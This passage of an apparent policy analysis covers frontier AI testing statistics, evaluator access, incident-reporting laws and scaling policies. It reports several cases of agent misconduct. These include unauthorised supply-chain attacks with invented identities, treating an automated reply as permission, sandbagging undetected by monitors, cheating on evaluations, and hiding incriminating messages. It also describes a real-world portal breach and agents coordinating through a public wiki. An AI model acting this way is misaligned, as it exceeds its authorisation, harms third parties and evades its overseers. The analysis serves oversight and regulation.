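Small gaps in puzzle scores deserve similar caution. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks. When AISI later compared it with GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The 4.4-point difference between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the models.

Test results that show no failure are harder to use, and officials deciding on a release will often have to rely on them. Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is:

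(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean result is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean result is 5%. For 10 runs it is 26%, since 0.74<sup>10</sup> is about 0.05. For larger numbers of runs, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance that the test misses a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses |
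|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses will occur about 1,000 times in a million uses, and popular models reach a million uses quickly. Ruling out a failure rate that high with reasonable confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At the typical price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range, these would cost about $500,000 in computing. They would take about 19 days if AISI could run 100 copies of the range at once. A government can afford this for one test of one model, but hardly for every danger it worries about. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves some of this money by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough and continuing where it is still uncertain.

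The arithmetic also holds only if the test runs resemble the uses that matter. Three thousand runs of one task without a failure provide very little evidence about a different task. Testers therefore learn more from varying the situations than from repeating one, even if they can run each only a few times.

Attackers benefit from repetition too, because they need to succeed only once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attempts to mislead it with instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, up from 96.23% previously. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have had a 98% chance of at least one success before the improvement and a 19% chance after it. With 1,000 attempts, the chance after the improvement would be 88%. Real attempts aren't independent,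 since attackers learn from each failure and a defender may notice and block them, but a per-attempt score still understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

### Testing what a model tends to do

Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack software it had no permission to touch. The test ran in a simulation, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. In such an attack, an intruder puts malicious code into a component that other programs use. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

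A completed attack requires skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model could score zero because it tried and failed. But differences in skill cannot fully explain the results, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models did.

After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. The experiment therefore measures the attack rate under one set of instructions and one kind of reply, and the rate would probably differ under others.

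OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. An automated check flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports. Both rankings may be correct, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to break a rule, whereas AISI's task was a hard hacking problem in which breaking one helped. A regulator that received only one of these results would form the wrong impression of the models.

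OpenAI's count also shows how rare the failures can be. Astra's rate was about one failure per 1,600 tasks, so a test of 100 such tasks would have found none about 94% of the time.

### What each level of access adds

Testers who use a model through its public interface have the same access as a customer or an attacker. This is the right access for testing safeguards, and it requires no agreement with the developer once the model is released. But it is bad for measuring capability, because if the model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling to do so.

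Testing a model without safeguards measures its underlying ability. It also approximates what someone who stole the model, or a user who found a good jailbreak, could do with it. But it exaggerates what ordinary users can get from the model, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect the performance of models with safeguards on. To judge a release, officials need to measure both the model's underlying ability and the effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

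Testers can investigate why a model did something if they have access to its reasoning traces, the text it produces while working through a problem. When Astra treated the automatic reply as permission, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers who saw only its actions could have attributed the attack to a misunderstanding.

A reasoning trace that shows nothing incriminating is no longer good evidence that a model isn't misbehaving. OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to do badly on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. The company stresses that it mostly saw such evasion when it had instructed the model to evade.

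Access to the weights allows the most thorough examination. Testers can run the model on their own computers, study its internal calculations, and retrain it to see which abilities emerge. They can also use secret questions without sending them through the developer's systems. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects independent testing before release to require controlled access to the model and perhaps the weights themselves. But every extra copy of the weights is another that someone can steal, so a testing body that holds them needs security as good as the developer's.

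Retraining the model during an evaluation is essential when a developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain it too. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but might not survive further training. Testing only the model as published would not have revealed this weakness.

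A government can test a model without asking anyone once its weights are public. AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, and found that the gap was 4 to 7 months in 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Licensing closed models can delay the spread of these capabilities by no more than that gap. AISI cautions that the figure does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

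### Why testers keep the questions secret

In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI and CAISSI unveiled DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Instructions for making a substance, for example, might help someone produce a useful material or a harmful one. Experts wrote the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

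Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale and the government hold the questions back because models learn from whatever text their developers collect. If the questions were on the internet, a later model could learn the answers by heart. Suppose a model can work out half the answers by itself and has memorised 40% of the questions. It would get all of the memorised ones right and half of the rest:

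0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

Publishing the 600 questions could let a model with only average knowledge of chemistry score 70%, which would beat the best honest result. It could also make a model look safer than it is, because a developer could train the model to refuse those questions and it might still answer them if they were reworded.

OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol, so the improvement was real, even if exposure in training had inflated the perfect score.

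Keeping the questions secret prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes. DualChem also doesn't directly measure what a beginner could make in a laboratory, because it only scores answers to questions. A direct test would give two groups of beginners the same practical task and let only one group use the model.

### Why a result may mislead

Testers can underestimate a model if their elicitation is too weak. AISI has found that raising the computing limit changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service could use more computing, give the model better tools, or have an expert steer it when it got stuck. Testers can address this by testing at several computing limits, publishing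 the results for each, and treating the measured ability as a minimum, as AISI does with Zero Energy.

Evaluations can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have. The mistake in Zero Energy's set-up had a similar effect because it let the models skip the first stage of the break-in. AISI has built software to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. Reading that record takes time, but if evaluators don't read it, a score may be too high or too low.

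Models can also recognise that they are in a test. AISI called this the main limitation of its supply-chain experiment, and it is not clear which way it distorts the result. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it concludes that the victims aren't real. Hiding the test is difficult. When AISI placed an agent in a closed environment in early 2026, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite countermeasures.

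More realistic tests help. AISI considers records of past incidents a good source for them because the records show what models have done in practice. It has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Neither approach will reliably reveal a kind of failure that no earlier model has shown. AISI calls this problem "an urgent and open technical question", as quoted by Help Net Security.

Testers also have limited time. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester with a single copy of the range could finish only about 16 runs in a 30-day access window like the one in the US arrangement. More copies would allow more runs, but only of tests that already exist. Zero Energy took five months to build, so a month of access is too short to create a new test for an unexpected ability. Testers can prepare by practising on earlier versions during training, and they can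 continue testing after release. The American centre did both with ChatGPT Agent, using early access to learn how the system worked and attacking the released product later.

A model may change after it is evaluated. AISI's two results for Mythos Preview were about a month apart, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave the stronger version to its partners. Anyone using the April result in May would have been relying on a test of a different model. The way a model is used can also change. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A model that was safe when it answered one request at a time may be less safe when it runs continuously.

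The usual remedy is to repeat the tests after any significant change, such as new training, new tools, more independence for the model or weaker safeguards. Belfield suggests that in a licensing system, the regulator could also order more tests, stronger protections or additional training before release if the tests did not show a model to be acceptably safe.

### When the test does the harm

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their systems. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

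In the worst incident, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the exercise by slipping malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

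It is not clear whether the agent understood what it was doing. At one point it reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably real, but it apparently still thought the developers were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters against hacking and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

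Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). At that rate, a ten-run test of Sol would have missed the behaviour three times out of four. Mythos 5's underlying rate is uncertain because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left its account details in public with an offer to cooperate, and later agents found and used them.

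Irregular, a private tester, had a similar accident. It told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error gave them some. The fictional company they were meant to attack happened to share its name with a real website, and one model broke into that site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 4 August.

During AISI's own incident in July, its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after three days of activity, although staff then stopped everything within an hour. AISI afterwards decided to restrict internet access unless testers could justify it, to monitor evaluations as they run, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. By the time of the Zero Energy tests, it was running evaluations with the internet off, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

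These precautions make tests safer but somewhat less realistic. A real attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model tested without the internet may score lower than it would if a criminal were using it. Testers can simulate the internet, as AISI did for Astra's supply-chain test, but the model may detect the simulation. For the most dangerous abilities, the loss of realism is probably worth it, because the alternative is to put people at risk who never agreed to take part.

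The incidents also showed that communication between testers and developers could be slow. AISI stopped the evaluation on 28 July but, by OpenAI's account, did not tell the company that its model was involved until 3 August. OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees scope, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers, and to set up clearer procedures for the two sides to notify each other of incidents.

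## What developers must report, to whom and when

Outsiders can test a model, but only its developer knows what it plans to train next, how its staff use the model and what its logs contain. Three laws require developers to share some of this information. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require little before training and much more at release or after an accident, although early information gives officials the most time to prepare.

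### Before and during training

The strongest early-reporting rule in the United States was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to keep the federal government informed about their training activities, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the order.

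If developers notify officials before training, officials can check their security before there are any weights to steal. Testers can also start work earlier on tests that take months to build, such as AISI's Zero Energy range. Reports during training can show officials that a model is improving faster than its developer expected, so they can test it earlier or ask for better protection of the weights.

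Neither state law requires such reports, though New York's comes closer by requiring a form of registration. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Developers file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It names the company, its main owners and three contact people. The company must renew it every two years or when something important changes.

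The filing requirement resembles a developer licence because operating without a statement is unlawful, but the law gives the office no safety grounds for refusing a statement. Officials learn who owns the company and whom to contact, but not what it is training. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

In the EU, a developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, of each model that meets the criteria for "systemic risk", as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens would reach the EU threshold at about 33 billion parameters and the American one at about 333 billion. The developer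 must give notice within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of knowing that it will, so the AI Office can start asking about a model before training ends and before the public has heard of it.

### Before internal use and at release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. New York has a similar rule, but developers there need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

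A quarterly summary can reveal that a company's staff already rely on a model that outsiders will not see for months, but it comes too late to influence the decision to start using the model. A developer that files a summary on 1 January and starts using a new model internally the next day can wait until April to report it. Neither law lets officials halt internal use because of what a summary shows. New York's office can pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows its officials to forward incident reports and employee complaints, but doesn't mention the summaries.

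In both states, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The report can come out on the day of release, so officials can't use it to delay a model, but they can compare it with the safety framework that each large developer must also publish. If a developer breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about complying with it, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

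Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign send the AI Office a model report. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's report explains how OpenAI assessed a model's risks and what it did to reduce them. It also explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail.

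Those conditions are probably the most useful part for a regulator. Suppose a developer accepts the risk of releasing a model that knows a lot about viruses because its filters stop almost everyone who asks for dangerous help. If an outside expert then defeats the filters in an hour, officials know that the case for release has failed, and they can demand a new assessment without first working out the developer's reasoning.

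OpenAI promises to update a report when it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. Otherwise, it considers an update every six months. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This avoids duplicate work, but people may keep using the older model long after OpenAI stops updating the report on it.

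### After an incident

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four branches:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

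Both laws define "catastrophic" by the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These are so high that if an agent acting on its own stole $900 million, injured nobody and did not deceive its developer, neither state would require a report. Only the deception provision covers near misses, although reports of near misses are the ones that give officials time to act.

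The EU's definition is broader. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* also lists breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. There is no minimum number of victims. The definition refers to AI systems, though, and the draft guidance leaves out general-purpose models, so developers have less help in applying it to a model still under test. The European Commission's *Recital 115* does make clear that an incident can arise from a model's development as well as its use.

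| Rule | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training, or planning to train, above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training activities, security of weights, safety test results | Federal government | Continuing | Statutory protection for confidential business information | None in the order; the Defense Production Act punishes wilful refusal |
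| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, release | A new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | The public | By release | Developer may redact | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, incident | Critical safety incident | Date, description, why it qualifies, any link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation |
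| RAISE Act, registration | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | Identity, owners, contacts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Beforehand, then every two years | Office publishes the companies' names, without contacts | $1,000 a day |
| RAISE Act, incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same office | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
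| EU AI Act, notification | Model meets the systemic-risk criteria | Notice with supporting information | AI Office | Two weeks | Commission publishes a list of models, protecting trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU model report | Release of such a model | Risk assessment, safeguards, why the remaining risk is acceptable | AI Office | Normally by release | Officials must protect trade secrets | Same, for breach of the Act |
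| EU AI Act, incident | Serious incident | Relevant facts and possible remedies | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Officials must protect trade secrets | Same |

New York's rules on internal use and release closely follow California's. Both states give a developer only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They require every frontier developer to report incidents but penalise only the large ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, just below the threshold for penalties, a $1 million fine would equal 0.2 percent of revenue. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

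### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

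OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

The breach probably did not meet California's definition of an incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, was injured or lost anything close to $1 billion. The only part of the definition that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. That exception does not apply, because this evaluation was about finding statistics. But the agent got round the Australian government's controls, and nothing in the public record shows that it deceived OpenAI to escape OpenAI's controls. The result would have been the same under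 New York's law, had it been in force.

The EU definition also looks like a poor fit. The disruption was reversible, and the agent didn't cause it, because the government took the portal offline as a precaution. The server held aggregate statistics. If the agent had opened patient records, the part of the definition covering fundamental rights might well have applied, because EU law protects personal data. Even then, the company could have argued that the Act did not cover an unreleased model causing trouble in Australia. Under California law, opening a million patient records would not have counted as an incident unless it caused enormous financial damage.

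If the definitions had been met and each reporting period had started on 12 August, California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, and New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August. The EU statute sets no number of days, but signatories of the Code of Practice accept limits of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, which would have ended on 17 August.

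OpenAI might dispute the starting date. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a company could claim that it discovered one only after finishing its investigation. New York's rule largely prevents this argument because the period also starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer can correct the details in an amended report. Kwon now says that it is better to notify people with partial information.

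Neither version of the deadline would have started running during the 55 days before OpenAI's review recorded the breach. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the breach without the email. A deadline that runs from discovery therefore achieves little unless the developer must also look for incidents. OpenAI says its search for similar cases, which covers about 50 petabytes of data, costs more than $500,000 a day. California's law gives the state some means of making large developers search, because their published frameworks must describe how they identify incidents and the state can penalise them for not following those descriptions.

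Even a report filed on time might not have reached the victim. The incident clauses of all three laws require the developer to report to its regulator, but do not separately require it to tell the owner of the system that its model broke into. California's officials may forward reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list.

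OpenAI's voluntary scheme has a related weakness. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing cases of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by its models that nobody intended. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying publication is reasonable because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, but this does not justify a delay in telling the affected system's owner, who needs those details to repair it.

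The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and they first saw the message a day and a half later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. A reporting law would have helped by giving the company an official channel, as California and New York do, and by making someone in government responsible for reading the reports.

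Australia is considering making reports of AI-related cyber incidents mandatory, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. If the law copied the American definition, it would not cover the breach that prompted the proposal. Unauthorised access to another organisation's system would be a better trigger for reporting, whether or not it caused harm. The FRONTIER Act's definition comes closer to this because it covers loss of control without injury.

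### What the European Commission can do with a report

The Commission could do little about an unsatisfactory answer until 2 August 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

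Since August the Commission has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can require them to provide documents and information by a deadline, and warn that false or incomplete answers may bring a fine. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access. It can order a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Finally, it can fine developers for breaking the rules or obstructing any of these steps.

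The Commission therefore has a power to suspend rather than a release licence to grant, and the reports supply the evidence for using it.

In late August the AI Office sent two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

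In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on a German case. Four outside researchers had found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a collaborative site for software developers, as a noticeboard, making 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. The filing does show that OpenAI has reported at least one incident with no obvious death, injury or serious damage.

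On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been filing reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She called information requests the usual first step and said investigations could follow. At that point, the Commission had announced no fines or model restrictions.

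### Secrecy and candour

Developers object that reports expose trade secrets, and a risk assessment may show competitors how a company trains its models. The state laws let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise for the public version, but it works less well for supervision because neither law requires developers to send the unredacted version to the state automatically.

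Leaks are a more serious danger than competition. A government file describing which model can break into hospital computer systems, and how its safeguards fail, would be valuable to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. California limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Governments can also reduce the risk by collecting less. Officials usually need to know that a model passed a dangerous threshold and how the developer tested it, but they can often do without the working attack that proved it. If they need to see the attack, they can inspect it at the company instead of keeping a copy.

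Public-records requests could defeat these precautions, so both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from disclosure. As a result, the public can't check how officials respond. In Australia, by contrast, a senator's request led to the release of almost 100 pages of messages, which revealed that the government took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. In one message, an official proposed asking OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

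California will instead publish annual summaries with the companies' names removed from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may easily guess which companies were involved, and officials may respond by leaving out the details that would make a summary useful. Publishing individual reports after the flaws are repaired would tell the public more.

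A report can become evidence against the company that files it. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination doesn't protect corporations, only individuals, but lawyers may still advise a company to write as little as possible. The concern applies to the Medicare case, because Australia is examining whether OpenAI's agent broke the law. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't stop a prosecutor from using the reported facts.

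Aviation goes further, letting pilots in the United States report safety problems confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish pilots, except reports of accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly bar penalties based on a prompt and honest report, but let officials act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. The law should still let victims sue, or a developer could escape liability for any accident by reporting it first.

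None of these protections solves selective reporting. Under OpenAI's framework, the company investigates an incident and then determines whether it must report it. A company may interpret the requirement in its own favor without being dishonest, or it can deliberately withhold a report. Comparing the number of reports can make this worse, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks. Regulators should therefore ask each company how many runs it reviewed and by what method, as well as how many incidents it found.

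They also need information that the company does not control. Both states let members of the public report incidents, and the DseWiki case shows what outsiders can find. California prohibits retaliation against employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but this new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

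### Reporting without a licence

A government can set up reporting without first building a licensing system. In 2023, Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed an information-sharing regime in which developers would tell the UK government about their most capable models. Officials could use the information to spot risks and decide what further regulation was necessary.

In 2024, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed broader reporting in "Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development". Developers would share safety-critical information with government, other developers and independent experts, and each group would receive the information it could use. Removing company names could make developers more willing to share. A competitor can check its own models for a newly discovered weakness without knowing whose model had it first, but a government needs the name if it wants to inspect the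 developer.

Such a regime works best when whoever receives the information can remove the danger. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could take its own portal offline without needing any power over OpenAI. Defences against biological weapons take a long time to build, so if a developer reports that a new model can guide a novice towards such a weapon, the most effective response may be to hold the model back. A government that can only receive reports would have to ask the developer to do that.

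## Guidance on scaling and release, and how it becomes binding

When a developer holds a model back, it usually does so under a scaling policy it wrote itself, which sets out the protections required once its models reach certain capabilities. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and these policies served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

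### What a scaling policy contains

A scaling policy first lists the risks it covers, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become serious. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model reaches High if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open a new one. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

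Each threshold has its own protections. Some limit what users can get from the model, and others make its weights harder to steal. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, a model that reaches the High threshold needs protections before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

Developers can't test for mass harm by causing it, so they use simpler tests as an early warning. The warning has to leave enough time to build the protections. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months, the developer tests for it every *t* months, and the protections take *s* months to build. Between the last test that raised no alarm and the day the protections are ready, the capability can grow by a factor of:

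2<sup>(*t* + *s*)/*d*</sup>

If the capability doubles every four months, the developer tests every three months and the protections take six months to put in place, the factor is about 4.8. The alarm would have to go off when a model is about a fifth of the way to the threshold, but few dangerous capabilities have a scale on which "a fifth" is meaningful. A developer can instead apply the protections whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI took this kind of precaution in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

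The policy also specifies who may decide to proceed. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's earlier policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. At both companies, the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for the business that will earn money from it.

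### What release guidance adds

A developer whose model crosses a threshold has options between keeping it secret and releasing it to everyone. The developer can stage the release, starting with a few partners and widening access as long as nothing goes wrong. It can reserve some features for trusted users, such as companies that repair software. It can also monitor how people use the model and, if it finds a serious problem, remove a feature, close an account or withdraw the whole model.

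Trusted access helps because filters have trouble distinguishing attackers from defenders. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of these but also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. It blocks 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1% of what it blocks is malicious. Many of the people blocked will be security workers, because their requests look most like an attacker's. A developer that verifies who these workers are and gives them separate access can keep the public filter strict.

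Withdrawing a model works best if the developer decides beforehand what would justify it. Once customers have built products on the model, withdrawal costs both them and the developer money, so both have a reason to explain away warning signs. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so any staged release has to happen before the weights are published.

### The British, Seoul and European documents

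The British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, just before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The document describes nine practices, including capability scaling, model evaluations, protection of weights and monitoring for misuse. Its guidance on scaling is voluntary and suggests that developers set thresholds in advance, attach protections to them and prepare to pause if the protections aren't ready.

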